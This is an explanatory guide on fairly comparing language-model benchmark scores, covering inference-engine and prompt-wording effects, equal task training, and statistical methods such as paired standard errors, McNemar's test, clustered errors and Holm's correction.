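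Some hosts save memory by storing the weights less precisely (quantization), and *compar:IA* warns that they may not disclose it. Hosts also vary in how much text they let the model process, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes. A routing service adds another uncertainty because it can send each request to a different host. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie show that open weights don't guarantee repeatable results under such a service, even when the model always picks the most probable token.

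Running the model on one's own computer removes the host but not the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and computes the tokens. Pape and colleagues, whose study Verma cites, compared five engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware throughout. These are the GSM8K scores of two of their five models:

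| Software | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 90.83% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 90.47% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 90.45% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 90.45% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 90.45% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 90.75% |

The DeepSeek model's scores span 16.6 points, while Qwen3 4B's span less than half a point. Qwen3 4B therefore leads by about 12 points with the reference program and 29 with Ollama.

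Two of Ollama's default settings explain most of the loss. Ollama added a token that marks the start of a text, even though Pape and colleagues had already prepared the full prompt. Removing it raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens and is bad for arithmetic because the working has to repeat numbers. Turning it off raised the score by 11.67 points. Together, the gains exceed the original gap, so their effects probably overlap. LMDeploy also added a start token, and removing it raised its score to the level of the better engines.

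Smaller differences remain after such corrections because engines round numbers differently. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Verma found that changing one component inside a single engine altered the text of 39% to 55% of responses. Most changes in wording leave the final answer the same, but some do not. On GPQA Diamond, switching off Ollama's prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier computations, raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

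Switching engines rarely changed the order of the models in this study, since most of the five had scores that were far apart. The exception was GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points with the reference program and trailed it by half a point with LMDeploy. An evaluator comparing closely matched open-weight models should run them all on the same engine, check its default settings, and repeat part of the test with the reference program.

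### Scores from developers' own harnesses

When a company announces a model, it usually tests the model with its own harness, which outsiders may not be able to see. Even public harnesses differ on a test as simple as GPQA Diamond, as Epoch AI's comparison of four of them shows:

| Harness | Default temperature | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness | 0 for models reached through an API | Step-by-step reasoning |
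| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Step-by-step reasoning and a fixed last line |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | 1.0 | The letter of the answer |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | A fixed last line |

Temperature controls how randomly the program picks tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable one. A single harness may also treat models differently. For example, OpenAI's simple-evals gives a one-sentence system prompt to several GPT models, a long one to two Claude models and none to reasoning models.

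These differences appear to have little effect on GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores matched independent runs. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no more than the variation between repeated runs of one set-up.

On tasks that require tools, the harness matters much more. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the company's own API than through the standard chat format that most hosts support. An evaluator who uses that standard format for every model may therefore badly underrate some of them. Using the access method each developer recommends is fairer for these tasks, as long as every model gets the same tools and limits.

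Some developers also have private tests. Liquid AI used an internal set of more than 50 evaluations to choose the design of its LFM2 models. This is a sound way for a company to choose between its own designs, since it can run the same tests on all of them. But outsiders can't use the results to compare LFM2 with another company's models.

A developer's score on a simple, public set of questions is reasonable provisional evidence, but evaluators shouldn't subtract one developer's score on an agent test from another's. If a developer's table includes an open-weight model, an evaluator can rerun that model with a public harness. A score close to the developer's suggests that the private harness works similarly on that test, although it can't show whether the developer took more care over its own model.

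### Giving every model the same task training

Even under identical conditions, a newer model may have an advantage because its developers trained it on tasks that resemble the test. For example, they may have added multiple-choice questions to its training data or chosen the data that gave the best benchmark results. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination with the test questions themselves. They regard training on similar tasks as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons.

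Their remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. They applied it to 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, in three steps:

1. They measured each model's accuracy as released.
2. They trained every model on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems.
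3. They measured accuracy again.

Newer models often use more computation in training, so they estimated the newer models' advantage at equal computation with this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise when log C passes c, and α sets how fast it rises. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models. ε is random variation.

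| Gap between newer and older models, in points | As released | After equal task training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The older models gained much more from the training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by training only some of the older models on the task. Those models scored higher than the untrained ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the actual gap between newer and older models. When both groups were trained on the task, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

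They also checked whether memorised questions could explain the gap. In the cloze formulation, which doesn't show the answer options, newer and older models scored within about a point of each other on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage there too. It is more likely that they had learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. This doesn't rule out contamination in later models, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test sets have since entered the training data of base models.

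Newer models can still be better than older ones despite these results. The equation compares models at equal training computation, and a model trained with more computation can score higher. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also note that small newer models can match much larger older ones, which makes them cheaper to run.

The same remedy makes rankings from different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

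There are several objections to equal task training.

Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't measure how a model performs now, which is what someone who will use it as it is needs to know. They accept this and recommend the method for choosing a model to train further. If a developer has taught a model to answer questions well, its users benefit from that training.

This method requires suitable data and a model the evaluator can train, which rules out withdrawn models and closed ones whose makers don't offer training. Zhang and colleagues used only models with up to 14 billion weights and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. They also dropped six benchmarks where the training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so their average may overstate how well the method works in general.

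*The result depends on the training data.* In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset, so an evaluator could favour a model by choosing data that suits it.

*The same training may help some models and hurt others.* *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models that had seen the MATH test set different numbers of times. Training on MATH's separate training set made models with little or no contamination better at predicting the test solutions, but made models that had seen the test set more than about ten times worse at it.

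Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no training data. The model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for matching the answer it gives most often to each question. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished, and only the version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept a consistent lead.

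Training on the test questions could inflate scores even without the answers, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The experiments used only small open-weight models, so they don't show whether the gains of much larger reasoning models would also disappear.

Giving models the same task training can also show that a difference between them is real. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares an ordinary model with one whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. The filtered model did worse on a multiple-choice test of that subject, possibly because it was less used to such tests. But it still did much worse after both models trained on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training split, so it probably lacked the knowledge.

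### A procedure for each pairing

**A closed model with an open-weight one**

1. Use the closed model's API, and request a dated version. Run the open-weight model on an engine whose default settings have been checked, or on a host that reproduces a known score.
2. Give both models the same questions. If the budget covers only 500 questions on the closed model, score the open-weight model on those 500 as well.
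3. Write the system prompt for both models, turn off tools that only one of them has, and give them comparable reasoning budgets.
4. Score the written answers of both, because the closed model may not provide probabilities.
5. Send failed requests again, and report failures that remain separately from wrong answers.
6. Save every reply with its date and any version information, since the closed model may change or disappear.

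**A new model with a withdrawn one**

1. Look for the withdrawn model's saved replies. If they exist, score both models' replies with the same current program.
2. Otherwise, rebuild the old protocol from the paper and its code, and check it with at least one anchor model that is still available.
3. Run the new model under the old protocol on the same questions. A score from its own announcement can't replace this run.
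4. Check whether the new model could have seen the questions in training. If it could, treat a small lead for it as weak evidence.
5. If the anchors don't reproduce their published scores, report the two results separately and don't calculate a difference.

Nobody can train the withdrawn model, so equal task training can't correct this comparison. But researchers can apply it to open-weight models from the same period to estimate how much of the usual gap between old and new models comes from training on the task.

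**A prompted model with a fine-tuned one**

A fine-tuned model may have learned from thousands of labelled questions, while a prompted model sees only a few. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to choose between two finished systems, but then the evaluator should report how much labelled data and computation each one needed. To compare the methods themselves, the evaluator can proceed as follows:

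1. Set aside the test questions, and make the same labelled questions available to both methods. One can train on them, and the other can use them to choose its wording and worked examples.
2. Run each model in the format that suits it, and read the answers with a program that accepts both formats. A fine-tuned model may have learned to give only a letter, while a prompted one may explain its answer first.
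3. If the weights are available, fine-tune the prompted model on the same data too. If it catches up, the original gap came from the task training and not from a difference between the underlying models.
4. Test both on a related task that the training data doesn't cover. A fine-tuned model that leads only on its own benchmark may have learned that benchmark's conventions.

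## Testing whether a difference survives rewording and chance

If one model outscores another on the same questions under the same protocol, its lead may still disappear when the evaluator rewords the prompt or draws other questions of the same kind. The evaluator can check for both before calling one model better.

### Early studies of wording and layout

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of few-shot prompts, keeping the worked examples and their order the same. One layout might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on the same line, while another might put them on separate lines or in capitals. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and tested open-weight models from the LLaMA 2 and Falcon families.

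The median gap between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA 2 13B, was 76 points. Larger models, extra examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5, a closed model, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56.

Layout also changed rankings. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under another layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, meaning, by convention, that equally good models would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Testing the models on more questions would therefore not have settled which was better.

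Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested models on reworded instructions in *State of What Art?*. They ran 16 open instruction-tuned models, plus four OpenAI models in a smaller test, on tasks from a set of 39 and scored about 6.5 million responses. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote about 200 versions of each instruction, and people removed the faulty ones.

Model rankings were strongly consistent across wordings on only 2 of those 25 tasks. On one reasoning task, T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. The same edit could also help one model and hurt another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

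These examples are extremes from a large pool, so an ordinary rewording matters less. But the differences between wordings were statistically significant for 21 of the 25 tasks.

### How much of the effect came from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how evaluators read answers. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. On the multiple-choice tests, they scored four open-weight models both by comparing the probabilities of the answer options and by having a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read a written answer.

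On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the four models also became more consistent:

| Average agreement between rankings under different prompts (1 is perfect) | Option probabilities | Judge reading written answers |
|---|---|---|
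| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

This comparison changes two things at once. Probability scoring doesn't require the model to write an answer, while the judge method has the model answer freely and then uses a tolerant judge to identify its choice. The steadier scores could come from the free-form answers, the judge's tolerance, or both.

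The prompts may explain why probability scoring did so badly. Five of the 12 ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option", before the choice, and four number the options instead of lettering them. If the harness looked for the choice at the start of the reply, it checked the wrong position for some prompts. Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing would give, and Qwen3-14B fell to a similar level when its chat template displaced the answer letter.

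Two of the other benchmarks come closer to isolating the effect of how answers are read, because both methods scored written answers there. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, agreement between rankings rose from 0.59 to 0.87 when the judge replaced a count of matching words. This supports Hua and colleagues' explanation. On MATH, agreement was 0.96 with either the judge or a program that recognises equal expressions. A good extraction rule can therefore do as well as a judge, although the MATH prompts differed only in their headings and worked examples.

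Running ARC-Challenge with written answers and a simple extraction rule would separate the effect of letting the model write its answer from the effect of using a judge. If the scores were as steady as the judge's, letting the model write would be enough to explain the steadiness.

Rewording changed individual answers even when people read them carefully. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark under every prompt, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Average accuracy can stay level despite these changes, because questions the model gets right only after rewording offset those it then gets wrong. Rankings of closely matched models on a hard test are less reliable, as the agreement of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond shows.

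Scoring probably also inflated the early results. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on most tasks. When Hua and colleagues tested an older model, Llama 2 7B, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8. But they did not rerun the earlier studies' tasks, so the share of those large effects that came from scoring is unknown.

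Probability scoring doesn't always make rankings unstable either. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on five rewordings of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities to determine each model's answer. Scores fell, but the rankings stayed fairly stable. The instruction and the layout of the options never changed, so the harness always read the answer from the same place. The models' average scores also ranged from 24% to 87%, and models that far apart rarely change places.

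### Wording still matters in some current tests

In Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, a spread that was not statistically significant. But a test with 198 questions can easily miss an effect of three or four points, so these runs rule out only a large effect.

The effect is larger when the wording determines whether a model can reason. In Manik and Wang's tests on ARC-Challenge, the prompt that allowed short reasoning beat the answer-only prompt by 31 points. The gap was 19 points when a second program extracted the answers from the same responses, so the extraction method explains some of the original gap, and the reasoning probably explains much of the rest.

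A prompt can also create a gain that has little to do with ability. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests of PoLar, a method that skips or repeats some of a model's layers depending on the question. With the original prompt, the method's first choice of layers raised accuracy only for two models that often gave answers in the wrong format. The gain disappeared when the prompt fixed the format, so it had come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

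### Mean, worst or best prompt

When an evaluator runs several prompts, the way they summarise the scores can change which model ranks higher. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions under five prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 79% | 84% |
| Prompt 3 | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt 4 | 77% | 70% |
| Prompt 5 | 76% | 56% |
| Mean | 78% | 76% |
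| Worst | 76% | 56% |
| Best | 80% | 90% |

The *mean* suits a general ranking because it estimates how well a model does with an ordinary prompt not tuned for it. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the mean to developers presenting a new model.

The *best* score suits a company that will build one fixed prompt into a product. The company should choose each model's prompt using one set of questions and measure accuracy on another.

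The worst score matters when users write their own prompts and a failure has serious consequences. Chance makes the lowest of several scores too low, and adding prompts can only lower it further, so every model should be tested on the same prompts. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of scores, from lowest to highest.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a score that combines the best and the mean:

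combined score = best × [1 − (best − mean)]

Model A gets 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784, and model B gets 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.774. The formula penalises a model whose mean score is far below its best. But the product doesn't show which of the two numbers is low, so it is more useful to report the mean and best scores side by side.

Running every question under every prompt is expensive. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen wording, which estimates the mean score across wordings from a single pass through the test. They repeated the pass 20 times. An evaluator comparing two models this way should give both the same wording for each question. The wordings don't need much checking by hand, since removing the faulty ones GPT-3.5 wrote hardly changed the rankings.

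### The standard error of an accuracy

A model that answers 77% of a test correctly might have scored 74% or 80% on other questions of the same kind and difficulty. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030, or 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 83%. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the same accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

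Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. Test makers don't draw questions at random, so the interval doesn't account for a benchmark being unrepresentative of its subject. The assumption still suits most comparisons, because people want to measure a skill, not performance on 198 particular questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are public. In that case only the listed questions matter, and the only randomness is in the answers.

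### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answered different questions, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE(gap) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)²]

If two models both score near 77% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.2 points, so the gap would have to exceed 8.3 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

When both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can do better by comparing them question by question. Strong models tend to fail on the same hard questions, and those shared failures say nothing about which model is better. Suppose two models produce these results on 198 questions:

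| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 136 | 24 |
| A wrong | 10 | 28 |

A scores 80.8% and B scores 73.7%, a gap of 7.1 points. For each question, let d be A's score minus B's, so that d is 1 on 24 questions, −1 on 10 and 0 on the rest. The paired standard error is

SE(paired) = √[variance of d/n]

The paired standard error of the gap is 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 from the unpaired formula. The unpaired 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.2 to 15.3 points and includes zero. The paired interval runs from 1.4 to 12.8, so A's lead is statistically significant.

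McNemar's test gives the same conclusion using only the 34 questions on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to favour A as B. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would then occur about 2.4% of the time, and this probability is the p-value. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies McNemar's test to every pair of its models. Most differences were significant, including the leads of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 over open-weight models, but differences between models with nearly equal scores were not.

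The paired calculation needs each model's result on every question, which published tables rarely give. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. For models with accuracy near 77% on GPQA Diamond, a gap therefore has to be about 6 points to be convincing. With one answer per question, o1's 4-point lead over o1-preview on that test is too small.

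### Very small tests

The formulas above rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets 10 out of 10, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the model's accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which Manik and Wang use, gives a more sensible range of 72% to 100%.

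Fisher's exact test compares two small samples without this approximation. Suppose one model answers 5 of 10 questions correctly and another answers all 10 of a different set correctly. If the models were equally good, all 15,504 ways of placing the 15 correct answers among the 20 responses would be equally likely. The second model gets all 10 right in 252 of them, and the first model does in another 252. The p-value is therefore 504/15,504, or about 0.03.

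So ten questions can show that two models differ, but only when the difference is very large. If the second model had got 9 right instead of 10, the p-value would have been 0.14.

The statistical test must also match the study design. If both models had answered the same ten questions, they would have differed on five of them, all in the second model's favour. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. Many papers on ChatGPT used samples only slightly larger than this.

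### Groups of related questions

The standard error is too small if the questions are not independent. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions in the same group:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are a model's scores on two different questions from one group, s̄ is its average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair within every group. If a model tends to get a group's questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

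Miller measured the difference with Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error, in points | Clustered error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. If a model always got all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong, the 2,500 questions would give no more information than 250, and the standard error of its score would be about 2.7 points. The measured standard error is 1.62 points, which is between that and the 0.86 points expected if all the questions were independent.

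Rewordings of one question also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their rewordings, when it estimates uncertainty. Repeated answers to one question need the same treatment, because an evaluator who asks 198 questions ten times each has 198 independent results, not 1,980.

### Randomness in the answers

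Most models pick tokens partly at random, so a second run on the same questions gives a different score. Even settings that should remove the randomness don't always do so. *MARO* (2026), which compares question-answering systems, cites evidence that the remaining variation can change rankings and is at least as large as some reported improvements on small benchmarks. In its own tests, it runs every configuration three times.

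Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error. Miller calculates that on a test whose questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

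Averaging helps more when the evaluator also pairs the results. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 |

On most of the tests examined, Wang found that pairing removes much of the error from the questions, and that most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the answers. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results.

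Setting the temperature to 0 is not a good substitute for averaging several answers per question. A model that got one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will, at temperature 0, always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, so the total error is as large as with a single random answer, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Temperature 0 can also shift the model's accuracy, so an evaluator should use it only to measure performance at that temperature.

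The standard deviation between repeated runs on the same questions measures only the randomness in a model's answers. A model that always gave the same answers would have a standard deviation of zero, but its score would still depend on which questions the test happened to include.

### Why more questions don't remove the effect of the prompt

If a comparison uses a single prompt whose wording favors one model, adding questions doesn't average out that advantage, because every question shares it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about the choice of prompt, judge and temperature, and shows that ordinary confidence intervals fail as a result.

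The three sources of error can be written together. Let t be the standard deviation of the true gap between two models from one prompt to another, w² the variance of the gap between questions, and v the variance from randomness in both models' answers. With P prompts, n questions and K answers per question in total, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

SE(gap) = √[t²/P + w²/n + v/(nK)]

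The table assumes that t is 2 points, w² is 1/12 and v is 1/3. The last two values follow from Miller's example if the models' success rates on the questions have a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Responses per model | Standard error of the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one prompt, one answer | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 questions, one prompt, five answers | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 questions, one prompt, one answer | 10,000 | 2.1 |
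| 1,000 questions, five prompts, one answer under each | 5,000 | 1.5 |

Testing five prompts on 1,000 questions each gives a better estimate than testing one prompt on 10,000, and it needs half as many responses. For the 10,000-question design, a formula that ignores the prompt would give an error of only 0.6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The real errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

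Someone who has already settled on a prompt can ignore t, because only the gap under that prompt matters.

### How many questions a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out before a test whether it is large enough. To have an 80% chance of finding a true gap of size g statistically significant, the number of questions must be about

n = 7.85 × V/g²

By Wang's approximation, the variance V of the difference between the two models' scores on a question is about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. For two models near 77%, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 560 questions, a gap of 3 points about 1,540, and a gap of 1 point about 13,900.

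Miller gives a lower figure, 969 questions for a 3-point gap, and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000. The 969 figure assumes no randomness in the answers. Miller also uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12, so the correct figure is about 730. If each model randomly samples one answer per question and the other assumptions stay the same, the test needs about 3,600 questions.

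Using the formula, Miller calculates that the smallest gap an evaluator can reliably detect with GPQA Diamond's 198 questions is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Correcting the slip lowers these to 12.9 and 6.8. GPQA Diamond is therefore too small to separate most rival models, however many times the evaluator repeats it.

### Comparing many models

A table of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, about two of these comparisons would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops a single statistical model for such tables, including those from tests with grouped questions.

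Holm's correction is a simpler remedy. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one less, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. Manik and Wang applied it to seven comparisons among their leading set-ups. One p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.11 and was no longer significant. The 1.8-point gap between their two highest weighted scores had a p-value of 0.21 even before the correction.

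They also drew 1,000 smaller sets of questions from their data, and the same model came first in 926 of them. That doesn't contradict the test, because the sets overlapped heavily and so varied less than sets of new questions would. Each draw took 238 of the same 500 questions from three of the benchmarks and every question from the fourth.

The software library *evalci* (2026) automates paired comparisons, clustered errors, Holm's correction and the choice of sample size. It corrects for every pair of models, not just the pairs reported.

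### A minimum routine

1. Decide how small a gap would matter, and calculate how many questions it takes to detect. If the benchmark is too small, add another one or accept that only large gaps will count.
2. Write about five prompts before seeing any results. Vary the wording, the layout and the labels of the options, but keep anything that changes the task, such as permission to reason, the same in all of them.
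3. Try each prompt on a few dozen questions, and fix the extraction rule if any model's answers are hard to read. Otherwise a reading error will look like an effect of wording.
4. Run every model on the same questions under every prompt. One answer under each prompt is usually enough, because it averages over prompts and random answers together.
5. Average each model's results for each question, subtract one model's average from the other's, and calculate the paired standard error of the differences. Use the clustered version if the questions come in groups, and an exact test if there are only a few dozen.
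6. Calculate the gap separately for each prompt. The standard deviation of these gaps, divided by the square root of the number of prompts, estimates the error from the choice of prompt. To combine it with the error from step 5, add their squares and take the square root. The result is slightly cautious, because both include some randomness in the answers.
7. Correct for the number of comparisons if there are more than two models.
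8. Call one model better if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. If the leader changes from prompt to prompt, name the prompts that favour each model. If the interval includes zero, the test has failed to separate the models, which doesn't prove that they are equal. An interval from −1 to 1 point rules out any large difference, while one from −8 to 10 rules out very little.

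## Reporting a comparison and judging a published one

Readers can judge a comparison only if the evaluator reports the protocol behind each score. For example, researchers have had to infer how Mistral prompted its models for its published ARC-Challenge scores. Biderman and colleagues inferred that the prompts showed lettered options, because only that kind of prompt gave scores consistent with the published one for Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model. Gu and colleagues listed the paper on Mistral-7B as probably using the cloze formulation. Both may be right, since Mistral could have changed its method between papers. In Biderman and colleagues' own zero-shot runs, switching from the cloze formulation to lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4%.

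### Harnesses and standards

Evaluators don't have to invent a protocol. They can start from several public harnesses and standards, which fix different things.

| Name and maintainer | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Harness, EleutherAI | A default prompt and scoring rule for each test | Which tests to run; users can change any default |
| HELM, Stanford | The tests as well as their prompts and scoring | Tests outside its set; how a rerun hosts the model |
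| OLMES, Allen Institute for AI | Every step of ten multiple-choice tests for base models | Chat models, written answers and agents |
| simple-evals, OpenAI | Prompts, system messages and default temperature for its tests | Tests outside its set |
| Inspect, UK AI Security Institute (a government body) | How the software queries models, handles errors and saves logs | Which prompts and settings suit the purpose |

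EleutherAI's harness comes closest to a common default. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain it, don't prescribe which tests to run, but they do choose how each test runs unless the user changes it. When existing practices conflict, they follow the first of these that applies:

1. the procedure that people who train models widely agree on;
2. a clear official implementation;
3. the procedure that people who evaluate models widely agree on;
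4. their own preference among the common implementations.

Biderman and colleagues give priority to trainers' methods partly because trainers rarely change their habits for evaluators. Some companies also withhold their models, so anyone who wants a comparable score has to copy the company's method. This policy keeps new scores comparable with published ones, but it gives the companies whose models are being tested the most influence over the test. Biderman and colleagues recognize the companies' interests and describe evaluations as "advertisements" as well as scorecards.

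Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES because they found that most developers didn't use earlier standards, and that those standards didn't always include reasons for their choices. They back each rule with earlier research or their own experiments. The rules on questions, worked examples and answer formats are detailed enough for others to build into EleutherAI's harness or HELM. Applying the same principles to mathematics or chat models requires further rules, and the public code is a starting point for writing them.

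Biderman and colleagues cite simple-evals, OpenAI's own test code, as proof that a developer can publish such code without its internal software. Inspect standardises how a test is run more than what it contains, although it also includes many public benchmarks.

### Why a shared harness doesn't settle fairness

A default prompt can suit some models better than others. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models zero-shot on ARC-Challenge, using two common prompt styles.

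| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Cloze formulation | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Llama 2 7B by 6.6 points in the first column and 29.6 in the second. A harness that offered only one style would treat all five models identically, but the size of the measured gap would still depend on which style it offered.

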